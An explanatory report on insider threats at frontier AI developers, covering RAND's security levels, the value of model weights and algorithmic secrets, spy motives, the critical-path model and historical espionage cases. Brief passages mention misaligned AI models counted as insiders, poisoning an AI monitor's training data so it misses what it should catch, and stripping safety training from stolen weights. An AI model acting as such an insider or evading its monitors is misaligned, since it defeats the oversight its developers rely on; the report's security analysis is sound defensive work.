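# Insider threats and personnel security at AI developers

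## What counts as an insider threat at an AI developer

An insider threat is the possibility that someone with legitimate access to an organization will cause harm through that access, whether deliberately, carelessly or under pressure. Intelligence agencies and banks have worried about this for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have an unusual asset to protect, a computer file produced by a training run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who copies the file has most of what that money bought.

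An insider is anyone with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or information. At an AI developer, that includes researchers and executives, as well as contractors who label data, the cloud company's technicians and outside testers with temporary logins. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who once had access and people who merely know how the organization works, so a researcher who resigned last year still counts. The definition doesn't depend on loyalty, job title or intent, since an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI models as well.

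### Why legitimate access defeats ordinary defenses

Most security tools exist to keep strangers out. A firewall blocks connections from unknown machines, and a login page rejects anyone without the right password and hardware key. Neither stops an employee, because the company issued the key. An employee copying a file to steal it uses the same keystrokes as one copying it for work. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA's New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action* points out that insiders also understand internal processes and may know where the controls are weakest. It gives the example of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that suffered a $400 million breach after criminals bribed overseas support agents to steal customer data.

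RAND (2024), a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts in security and AI about how an attacker might steal a model. The experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. Controls that slow down a dishonest engineer also slow down an outsider who has taken over an employee's account or laptop, because that outsider looks like the employee to every system on the network.

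### What insiders can reach

The best-known target is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND argues for guarding them because they cost far more to make than to use, which makes them tempting to steal. Making them takes enormous computing power, training data and know-how; published estimates put the computing bill at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using them takes only the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into) and enough hardware to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These figures are for models from 2023.

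Once someone has copied a model's file, nobody can recall the copy. While a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can log what people ask, refuse requests, close accounts and repair faults, but none of these controls apply to a copy running elsewhere. Whoever holds the file can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart noted in a talk on protecting data centers (*Security*, 2025). A court might order a thief to delete a copy, but further copies cost almost nothing to make. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

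The size of model weights helps defenders, because a frontier model fills terabytes, and moving that much data takes time and leaves traces. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and results that let a developer train better models, lack this protection. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites security experts who said a transformative idea could leak in a casual conversation at a party. Small secrets can also be valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

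Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build any. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made each later model markedly more usable. A criminal gang would therefore probably prefer the weights, while a rival laboratory or a state with its own AI program might well prefer the method.

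For other assets, tampering is a greater concern than disclosure. RAND considers training data less proprietary because much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers, but an insider who can alter the data can alter the model trained on it. An insider could also edit a deployed system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every user's conversation, and a single edit would change the product for all its users at once.

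Unreleased models are often more dangerous than the ones on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around mid-2026, lists several kinds that staff use internally: models without the usual refusals, models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior, and models tuned to show the most harm they could do in fields such as biology. Outsiders will also pay for strategic information, such as release dates, chip purchases and known weaknesses in the company's own security. Many of the people who know this information don't work with models.

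### Sorting insiders by intent and harms by kind

Countermeasures work on some insiders and miss others, so it helps to separate the people by what they meant to do.

| Class of insider | What sets the class apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Knows the act is unauthorized and chooses it, for money, grievance or conviction | A support agent takes a bribe to copy customer records |
| Careless | Means no harm, but ignores a rule or slips | An employee misconfigures a publishing system and exposes news of an unreleased model |
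| Deceived | Acts on a false belief that an outsider has planted | A researcher explains an unpublished method to a "recruiter" who works for a rival |
| Coerced | Acts under threat | An engineer gives up a password after someone threatens a relative |
| Planted | Sought the job in order to do the harm | An intelligence service gets its own operative hired as a programmer |

CISA uses slightly different categories. It separates negligence (knowing the rule and ignoring it) from accident, and adds categories for insiders who collude with outsiders and for contractors and vendors. But collusion and contract status describe a person's connections, which someone with almost any intent can have. The bribed support agent in the table, for example, is malicious and colluding, and may also be a contractor. RAND's list of human-intelligence methods, which includes bribery, extortion and "candidate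 placement", covers some of the same threats from the attacker's side.

"Malicious" is an awkward word for an employee who gives documents to a journalist because the company seems to be hiding a danger. The act belongs in the first row of the table because it is deliberate and unauthorized, whether or not it is wrong or legally protected.

The harms include theft, leaks and sabotage. Theft is taking an asset for one's own use or someone else's. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. A leak exposes information to people who have no right to it, whether or not anyone stole it, as when Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026. Sabotage damages or corrupts something the organization depends on. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post from 2025, gives the example of an attacker who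 plants a hidden flaw in an AI monitor's training data so that the monitor fails to detect what it should.

Misuse means using access for a purpose the company never approved. An engineer who uses an unrestricted internal model for private hacking commits misuse even if the weights never leave the company. Sometimes other people gain the use of an insider's access. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access in April 2026 to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model then on limited release.

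Any class of insider can cause a leak, and most can cause the other harms. Examples include a careless leak, a coerced theft, and sabotage by a planted engineer.

### RAND's Security Levels

Most discussion of AI developers' security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The scale has five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should stop. RAND measured the attackers' resources in people, time and money. It also compiled a benchmark for each level, which lists the minimum measures a system would probably need, including all those from the levels below.

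| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough size of the operation | Measures aimed at staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Regular training and drills |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money but real access | An insider-risk program; approval by more than one person for sensitive actions; software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
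| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A more advanced insider-risk program; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND excluded them from the threats SL2 addresses, but warned that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore fully meet SL2 and still be vulnerable to a single disgruntled engineer.

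SL3 does not settle the matter either. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against each costs about the same, and acknowledged that the measures only partly overlap. A company close to SL3 might therefore be well defended against gangs but poorly defended against its own staff, and its security level alone would not show this. SL3 also covers only insiders with modest means. An insider working for a foreign intelligence service has a state's money and expertise, and belongs with the attackers of SL4 or SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, rely mainly on dividing the secrets among separate groups of staff so that no one person can collect them all. The division is informal at their second level, formal at the third, and enforced by encryption at the fourth. The encryption should confine even an operative planted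 by a state to one area of research, though they concede that detecting such an operative remains difficult.

The scale measures protection against the theft of weights, so a high score implies little about sabotage or misuse. A developer can also be at one level for its weights and another for its secrets. RAND's experts disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Companies also apply the levels loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind ties its required security to the goals of RAND's levels rather than to the listed measures.

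In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. In 2025 a task force of about 40 people, which Thiergart co-leads, set out to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of what SL5 would require.

### Where the leading developers stand

No developer has published an independent audit against RAND's security levels (SLs), so the available figures are estimates by people with varying amounts of inside knowledge. In May 2025 Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. This may have been generous, since Thiergart said in the same talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 benchmark rules out.

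About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the frontier companies broadly at SL3. The essay drew partly on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which describes a few measures at or near SL4, including a rule that machines may run only approved programs.

The newest estimate, which is less favorable, comes from a December 4, 2026 *Financial Times* report on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report and the replies to it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is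 a fair objection to the figure's precision, because many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3, such as who can approve what, are hard to see from outside.

Still, the three estimates are similar, and none puts a leading developer securely at SL4. The December report's estimate of "at or just below SL3" matters more for insider threats than the Chinese hackers that coverage focused on, because SL3 is where protection against an ordinary dishonest employee is supposed to begin. Faisal writes that Anthropic, in an August 2026 risk report, described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer meets the bar of protecting against such threats.

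## Why insiders act, and how an employee becomes an offender

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders turned against their organization only after joining it. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) describes a similar finding from a US government project that interviewed 30 imprisoned spies, who had usually not considered espionage until they already held a position of trust. Even perfect screening of applicants would therefore not prevent most insider threats at an AI developer, so what happens to employees after they are hired also matters.

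### The MICE list of motives

Intelligence officers often sum up the reasons for spying as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney and Irvin trace the list to the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States, though they suspect the idea was already common.

People who act for money may be greedy, or they may need to pay for a child's schooling or a relative's medical treatment. Ideology is a belief about how the world ought to be, which may drive the act or only excuse it afterwards. Coercion works through fear, usually of punishment or exposure. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013) reports that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced people are often resentful and do only enough to stay out of trouble. Ego includes the wish to feel important, the thrill of fooling colleagues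 and the urge to get back at an employer.

The categories overlap. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, wanted $50,000 to pay off debts, but later said the money mattered "because of what it said about me" (quoted in Herbig 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*). High salaries at AI developers may therefore protect less than expected, since a well-paid engineer can still feel like a failure. Charney and Irvin add that the list did not come from research, and that its categories are so broad that an investigator can fit almost any case into one of them.

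Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful, partly because it leaves out how a recruiter influences a person. Burkett prefers six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking and social proof (the tendency to do what others seem to be doing). To use reciprocation at an AI company, a recruiter posing as a friendly consultant might pay a researcher to explain a published paper, then find the researcher's cousin an internship, then ask about a detail that the paper left out. No single request looks like espionage, and each favor makes the next request more awkward to refuse.

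### What the PERSEREC studies found

The fullest public evidence on motives comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research center. Herbig's 2017 report for the center covers 209 Americans who began espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Coders read press accounts, biographies and published case histories, listed each person's motives and, where there were several, judged which came first. They divided the MICE category of ego into disgruntlement, thrills, recognition and ingratiation (acting to please someone). "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, so it covers most of the MICE category of ideology.

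The table shows the percentage of people for whom each motive was the only or main one. The columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44 | 63 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 22 | 18 | 35 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Ingratiation | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Coercion | 7 | 0 | 0 |
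| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Money was the most common motive in every period, but since 1990 it has led divided loyalties by only one person, 25 to 24. Herbig attributes the rise of divided loyalties partly to easier travel and communication and partly to the growing number of people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. The study had also widened its definition of espionage to include leaks and export offenses, so some of the rise may reflect a different mix of cases.

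Over the same decades, the share of spies with more than one motive rose from 35% to 54% and then to 67%. Money played some part for 37 of the 67 people in the most recent group, or 55%. Herbig's summary gives a lower figure, 28%, because it measures money's share of all the motives coded, and most people had more than one. Coercion played a part for only two people. Recognition was rarely the main motive, but it played a part for 18, compared with 2 of the 68 people in the earliest group. Recruiters seem to know this. "They appeal to the ego," a researcher says in Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, which reports on a Swedish study of 70 people convicted of espionage between 2008 and 2024, 47 of them with links to Russia.

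Of the Americans who began spying after 1990, 68% received no payment. Their lack of payment does not prove idealism, because the authorities caught half of all unpaid spies across the three periods before they had delivered anything. About 60% of the post-1990 spies volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited three-fifths of the rest, and family or friends recruited the others. An employer on guard only against foreign recruiters would have missed about three-quarters of the post-1990 group.

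These percentages shift easily. The Washington Times (2008) reported that in the study's 2008 edition, the main motive was ideology or foreign allegiance for 17 of the 37 people who had spied since 1990, and money for 10. Nine years later, with 30 more people counted, money was ahead again. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the unpaid share in the 2008 edition was 80%. Herbig warns that the numbers are too small to support more than simple counts, and that ranking a stranger's motives from published sources is subjective. The database also excludes engineers who take code to a domestic start-up, because that is not espionage. For an AI developer, the mix of motives and the number of volunteers are probably safer guides than any single percentage.

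### The critical-path model

Many employees want money or resent a manager and never steal anything. Of the 209 spies in Herbig's records, a third reportedly had trouble with debt, and about one in ten had marital problems in the six months before they began spying. In some cases, a small event in a long crisis, such as another lawyer's bill during a divorce, triggered the spying. Much of this information is missing, so the true shares could be higher. But Herbig gives no matching figures for colleagues who never spied, so it is unclear whether the spies had unusually troubled lives.

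*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a critical path to a hostile act. It starts with personal predispositions, followed by stressors, concerning behavior, and a poor response by the organization. Risk grows as these factors accumulate, but sensible management can stop the progression before the person commits the act.

Predispositions are what someone brings to the job. Shaw and Sellers include medical or psychiatric conditions that affect judgment, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, and contacts or travel that suggest ties to an adversary. They cite a study in which 20 of 24 convicted spies had problems with alcohol. They also cite an early study of insiders who attacked computer systems, which found that 30% had serious earlier violations, such as arrests for fraud or violence.

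A stressor is any event that takes effort to adjust to, including a welcome one such as a promotion. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave controlled information to a foreign government. A poor review, a stressful workplace or a quarrel with a colleague was enough to count, and few people work in an office for several years without one, so the high figure is unsurprising. Shaw's later article, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, added stressors that affect a whole workforce at once, including mergers, layoffs and fights over leadership.

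Under pressure, some people begin to miss work, argue with coworkers, break security rules or fail to report foreign travel. Among insiders who attacked their employers' computer systems, 80% had already come to the employer's attention for such behavior.

Much then depends on how the employer responds. Managers may ignore the behavior, or never hear of it because privacy rules and separate departments prevent information from being shared. They may also overreact. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost the job for spying on executives' messages, hacked the company several years later, and blamed the humiliating way security staff had handled the matter. In a study of critical infrastructure, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage. This does not prove that dismissal caused it, since companies tend to dismiss people who are already causing trouble.

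Insiders usually have to prepare before they act, and other people can notice the preparation. In a study of financial firms, someone else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of the attacks.

### One invented engineer on the path

Kessler, an invented engineer, maintains the storage system where an AI developer keeps its model weights. Kessler left two earlier jobs after feuds with managers, and at one copied code onto a home computer. An old college friend of Kessler's runs a website that hosts leaked models. Many good engineers have something like this in their past, and it would hardly justify not hiring Kessler.

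In Kessler's third year, a divorce brings legal bills and a second rent. Kessler's main project then goes to a newer colleague in a reorganization. Kessler starts picking fights in the company chat, skips a security course and asks for access to an unreleased model, though the job doesn't require it. The manager approves the request to avoid another quarrel. Human resources knows about the fights and the security team knows about the access, but neither tells the other. The manager finally gives Kessler a curt warning that Kessler may be gone by spring, but Kessler's access doesn't change.

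Kessler copies a small file to see whether anyone notices, and nobody does. Kessler then copies the model weights over several weeks. By then Kessler has every motive on the MICE list except coercion. A buyer has offered money, and Kessler believes that the company does not deserve to keep such a model to itself and that the theft will show everyone who really understood the system. A PERSEREC coder would have to decide which motive came first.

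The manager could have intervened with little effort by explaining the reorganization in person, giving a reason for refusing the access request, or offering some leave during the divorce. Kessler might then have stayed bitter for years without ever touching the weights.

### How well the model predicts

Kessler's story is persuasive partly because it starts from a known ending, and the critical path has the same weakness. Shaw and Sellers built it from people who had already offended, and anyone who searches an offender's past for warning signs will find some. Ana Montes, for example, spied for Cuba from inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency for more than 16 years. Shaw and Sellers mention that she once left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and had alienated colleagues. But Burkett notes that the agency promoted her and gave her several awards for exceptional analysis, so a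 supervisor at the time would have had little reason to dwell on the meeting.

The model's last step is also hard to disprove. Shaw and Sellers count both doing too little and reacting too harshly as poor responses, so almost anything an employer did before an offense can qualify.

Even a much better model could flag mostly innocent people, because offenders are rare. Suppose that 10 of a company's 5,000 employees will one day steal something serious, and that a screening test identifies 9 of them while wrongly flagging only 5% of everyone else. The test would also flag about 250 honest people, so more than 96% of the employees under suspicion would be innocent. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to offend, and that the ability to predict who will do so is "not well established".

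*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post, also points out that applicants can hide traits such as deceitfulness and aggression from personality screening. Companies rarely report insider cases, for fear of embarrassment, so known offenders may not resemble unknown ones. An insider who is calm, solvent and well liked might never fit the path.

The model is better suited to cases where an employee has already attracted attention. An investigator can use it to decide what to look into next, and a manager can use it to avoid making the situation worse. Shaw's later article calls it "a useful heuristic", which seems about right. Its most practical element may be the employer's response, because that is the part an employer controls.

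### Beliefs that could motivate insiders at AI developers

The path fits people who act from conviction less well, since they may have excellent reviews and no debts or grudges. Burkett writes that counterintelligence officers consider an ideological agent a much greater threat than one who wants money. Shaw has since added "social identity stress" to the model, meaning a conflict between an employee's norms and the organization's. Such conflicts can easily arise at AI developers, because people who build AI disagree about how dangerous it is and who should have it.

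Holding a strong view on these matters does not make someone a threat. People can act on such views by arguing, publishing or changing jobs. A company cannot identify one thief by a belief that half the staff share, and treating that belief as a warning sign would mostly lead employees to hide their views.

Belief in open release begins with a worry about concentrated power. If a few companies control the best models, everyone else has to accept their prices and rules, and outside scientists cannot check their claims. Publishing the weights would change that, and some developers do publish theirs. An employee could conclude that the company has no right to withhold its model and that leaking it would be a public service. But a leak cannot be undone, and if a thousand people have access and each follows their own conscience, the decision falls to whoever is most confident that nothing will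 go wrong. A commenter on the 2023 forum post argues that disagreement over open release raises the underlying risk at large AI laboratories, but gives no examples. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND counted did happen, but nobody can tell why someone leaked a model just from finding the file online.

Other employees may fear that the company is building something dangerous. They may reason that the harm could fall on people who never agreed to the risk, that management has an interest in playing it down, and that outsiders cannot object to risks they don't know about. These are reasons to speak up, and the law protects some disclosures. A few people might decide that only delay matters and see corrupting a training run as a way to prevent harm. People outside AI have leaked for reasons of conscience, as Edward Snowden did when he released documents on US surveillance programs.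 This report treats sabotage to slow AI down as a hypothetical scenario. Such sabotage could fail or backfire, because the developer may restore a backup within days, and any serious delay could let a less careful rival take the lead.

National loyalty is the best documented of these motives, at least among spies in general, judging by the figures for divided loyalties. A patriot who believes that advanced AI models will determine which countries are strong might want to help the home country keep up. Someone less patriotic might still think that two well-matched powers are safer than one with a monopoly. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) lists among threats from China the indictment of Leon Ding, a Chinese national accused of uploading more than 1,000 files of confidential Google information to a personal account. His nationality and the alleged uploads don't establish his motive,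 and people who help a foreign state are sometimes protecting relatives there. Birthplace is also a poor guide, since 65% of the American spies in PERSEREC's 2008 edition were native-born, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Attachment to a model is the least familiar motive. An employee who believes a model has feelings may see deleting or retraining it as an injury, and copying its weights as a rescue. In 2022 Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had become convinced that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient and had published conversations with it. Google said he had broken its data-security policies. Smuggling out weights for this reason would go much further than publishing transcripts, and is a hypothetical scenario. A developer could weaken the motive by promising to preserve the models it retires.

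People who act for a cause may also be wrong about whom they are helping. Herbig describes a Pentagon weapons analyst who spied mainly for money but believed the secrets were going to Taiwan, when the buyer was passing them to Beijing. An AI engineer who would never knowingly help a foreign intelligence service might send files to an open-source foundation or a safety group that such a service had set up.

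## Spies and leakers in nuclear programs, intelligence agencies and technology firms

AI developers have had few public insider cases, so most evidence on how such cases unfold comes from nuclear laboratories, intelligence agencies and, more recently, social media companies. The cases of the eight people below are the best documented. Prosecutors never showed that Wen Ho Lee, one of the eight, gave secrets to anyone.

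| Person | Position | Active | What exposed the person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist on the atomic bomb | 1941–1949 | Decoded Soviet cables, then a confession | 14-year sentence, of which he served nine |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | From 1944 | Decoded Soviet cables | No charges |
| Wen Ho Lee | Weapons programmer at Los Alamos | 1993–1997 (copying files) | A search of his computer files during a spy hunt | Guilty plea to one of 59 counts |
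| Aldrich Ames | CIA counterintelligence officer | 1985–1994 | Bank deposits that matched his meetings with a Soviet diplomat | Life sentence |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence agent | 1979–2001, with gaps | Information that reached the FBI in 2000 | Life sentence |
| Edward Snowden | Contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA) | 2012–2013 | He named himself | US charges; lives in Russia |
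| Ahmad Abouammo | Media partnerships manager at Twitter | 2014–2015 | An FBI investigation | Guilty verdict in 2022; one count overturned in 2026 |
| Ali Alzabarah | Engineer at Twitter | 2015 | A warning from intelligence officials | US charges; fled to Saudi Arabia |

### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, had opposed the Nazis as a Communist student and then fled to Britain. In 1943 he joined a British team in New York studying uranium enrichment for the Manhattan Project, the American-led program to build an atomic bomb. The British vouched for him, and the Americans made no further inquiry. By August 1944 he was at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, where according to the Nuclear Museum he specialized in implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze a bomb's core until it detonates. He passed what he learned to Moscow through a courier, Harry Gold.

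Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, attributes Fuchs's spying entirely to ideology. His colleagues suspected nothing. Fuchs later described keeping two compartments in his mind, one for friendship and one that stopped him when he came close to giving himself away. Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he began spying. In his seventies he said he had been thinking of the balance of power. Wellerstein distrusts a motive described so long afterward and suspects that ego played a large part, which the older Hall seemed to accept.

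The laboratory's security staff tapped telephones and read letters, but Wellerstein points out that they caught no spies there. American codebreakers did, after they learned to read some of the Soviet Union's wartime cables. Dombey (2010), in *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics*, explains how investigators identified the spy codenamed CHARLES in the cables. According to one cable, CHARLES had flown to Chicago, which pointed to Fuchs, who had made an official trip there in late 1944. Rudolf Peierls, a senior British theorist with a Russian wife, was also an obvious candidate, but he had stayed at Los Alamos during that trip.

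The cables were inadmissible in court, and using them publicly would have revealed that the Americans were reading them, so the case against Fuchs depended on his confession. Another cable gave Hall's full name, but he had used a different courier, so Gold's testimony was useless against him, and the FBI left him alone.

The project's managers had tried to limit such losses by dividing the work into compartments, so that most people knew only their own part. This did limit what some spies could pass on. Russell McNutt, an engineer at the company designing the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, gave Moscow two plans of the plant but had no access to work on the bomb itself. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at a reactor project in Canada, handed over about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium but knew nothing about weapon design.

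Compartments did much less to restrict Fuchs, partly because they limit specialists more than talented generalists whom several teams want to consult. Dombey notes that very few scientists understood critical mass, uranium separation and implosion in detail, but Fuchs's duties took him from one subject to another. In April 1945 Moscow praised his latest report for including its first information on the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, which was not his specialty. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, also let scientists discuss their work freely inside the fence because he thought this would produce the bomb sooner.

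### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on it, said in an interview that the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Physics Today puts Fuchs's contribution at a year or two, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years.

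These figures agree, but nobody can check them against a Soviet program that had no spies. Some of the people making the estimates also had reputations to protect. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers credited the bomb to their own information, and angry scientists published records of what they had worked out for themselves. According to a CIA history, American analysts predicted in 1946 that a Soviet bomb would appear between 1950 and 1953, but they had very little evidence, so their prediction is a weak baseline for measuring the time saved. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the saving, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work independently.

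Soviet physicists had reasons to repeat the research that spies had passed to Moscow. Moscow did not fully trust the material, and the scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, could not tell his colleagues where it came from. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing the historian David Holloway, describes Kurchatov dropping hints in seminars and proposing promising lines of research, which other physicists then had to follow up. The information helped them avoid false trails, but Soviet industry still had to build the reactors and make the plutonium.

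After Hiroshima, some scientists argued that the one secret worth keeping, that a bomb would work, was now public. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, disagreed. As Wellerstein reconstructs the argument, Groves and other better-informed generals wanted secrecy to make a rival's bomb more expensive and delay it by years, since the rival would have to rediscover many practical techniques. They did not expect secrecy to prevent a rival bomb forever. On that view, spies who saved a rival a year or two did real damage.

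### Wen Ho Lee and other wrong suspects

The hunt for spies also harmed innocent people. British officers opened Peierls's mail and ordered a tap on his phone before deciding that he was loyal. In 1957 the United States barred him from its secrets anyway, and he gave up a consultancy at Britain's nuclear laboratory. Four years after his death, a magazine article accused him of being another spy mentioned in the cables. Notes from KGB files later showed that this spy was McNutt.

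Wen Ho Lee, an American born in Taiwan, worked at Los Alamos on computer programs that simulate nuclear explosions. In the mid-1990s US officials came to believe that China had obtained details of the W88, an American warhead, and Energy Department investigators focused on Lee early. A former counterintelligence chief at the laboratory later said that the investigators had picked him because he was ethnically Chinese.

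The FBI never established that Lee had given China anything, but it found that he had copied large amounts of weapons code from a secure network to an unsecured one and to portable tapes, several of which have never been recovered. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts but did not accuse him of passing secrets to anyone. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case weakened when an FBI agent admitted giving the court inaccurate testimony about Lee's conduct. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information and was released. Judge James Parker, who had refused him bail based on the government's claims, apologized to him in court and said the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation".

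Lee had broken an important rule, and any decent system for recording file transfers should have flagged him. But the copying didn't show his motive, and investigators who already suspected espionage treated it as confirmation.

### Ames, Hanssen and the ignored signs

Aldrich Ames fits the critical path closely. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) lists heavy drinking, a briefcase of secret papers left on a subway train, an unreported romance with a foreign national and a divorce that left him in debt. In 1983 the CIA nevertheless put him in charge of counterintelligence for its Soviet operations, which let him identify almost every Soviet official secretly working for the agency. Nobody had told his new managers about his drinking in his previous post.

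In April 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames offered the Soviet embassy information he considered worthless and asked for $50,000. He got the money in May and thought he was finished. On June 13, unprompted, he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the best American sources. The Soviets executed ten of the agents he betrayed. Ames had carried five to seven pounds of paper out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags. The agency had dropped random exit searches years earlier because employees found them inconvenient.

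The CIA knew by the end of 1985 that it was losing Soviet agents, but it did not firmly connect the losses to Ames until 1992. Another traitor, Edward Lee Howard, was responsible for some of them. Investigators also suspected broken codes or an intrusion at the Moscow embassy, and the KGB gave them false explanations. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames, who had seemed short of money three years before, now had an expensive house. He had paid $540,000 for it in cash on a salary of less than $70,000. The only investigator assigned to the matter soon left for a two-month training course and then had to follow other leads.

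Ames said that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia, and a brief inquiry there seemed to support him. He also passed a polygraph. Another officer in the same division had already come under suspicion for high spending, and lost access to sensitive operations despite proving that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. Ames, whose inheritance story was false, moved to a job where he could see data on nearly every American double agent. His bank records finally exposed him by showing large deposits after his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

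Robert Hanssen's private life would have raised fewer questions than Ames's. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), his colleagues saw a devout Catholic with six children and strong anti-Communist views, who had no drinking or gambling problem. He began selling secrets in 1979, stopped in 1981 after his wife caught him with a Soviet message, and spied again from 1985 to 1991 and from 1999 until his arrest. His motives included money, low self-esteem and a lifelong fascination with espionage. He gave Moscow thousands of pages, including American plans for nuclear war, and contributed to the deaths of at least three sources. Ames had already betrayed two of them, so each man's spying helped hide the other's.

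The clearest warnings about Hanssen concerned how he handled information. He told secrets to people who had no need to know them. He broke into colleagues' hard drives and then reported the break-in himself, as though he had been testing security. When technicians found password-cracking software on his computer, he said he had wanted to connect a color printer. Nobody recorded these incidents in his personnel or security file. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, and the supervisor did nothing.

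Hanssen also searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system logged the searches, but the FBI reviewed its logs only when someone had made an allegation. In 1999 he learned from the same system that the FBI was hunting a spy and suspected an innocent CIA officer. Years earlier, an FBI task force had tried to list who knew about two betrayed sources but found the records too poor to do so. The task force investigated no one and reported no evidence of a spy in the FBI.

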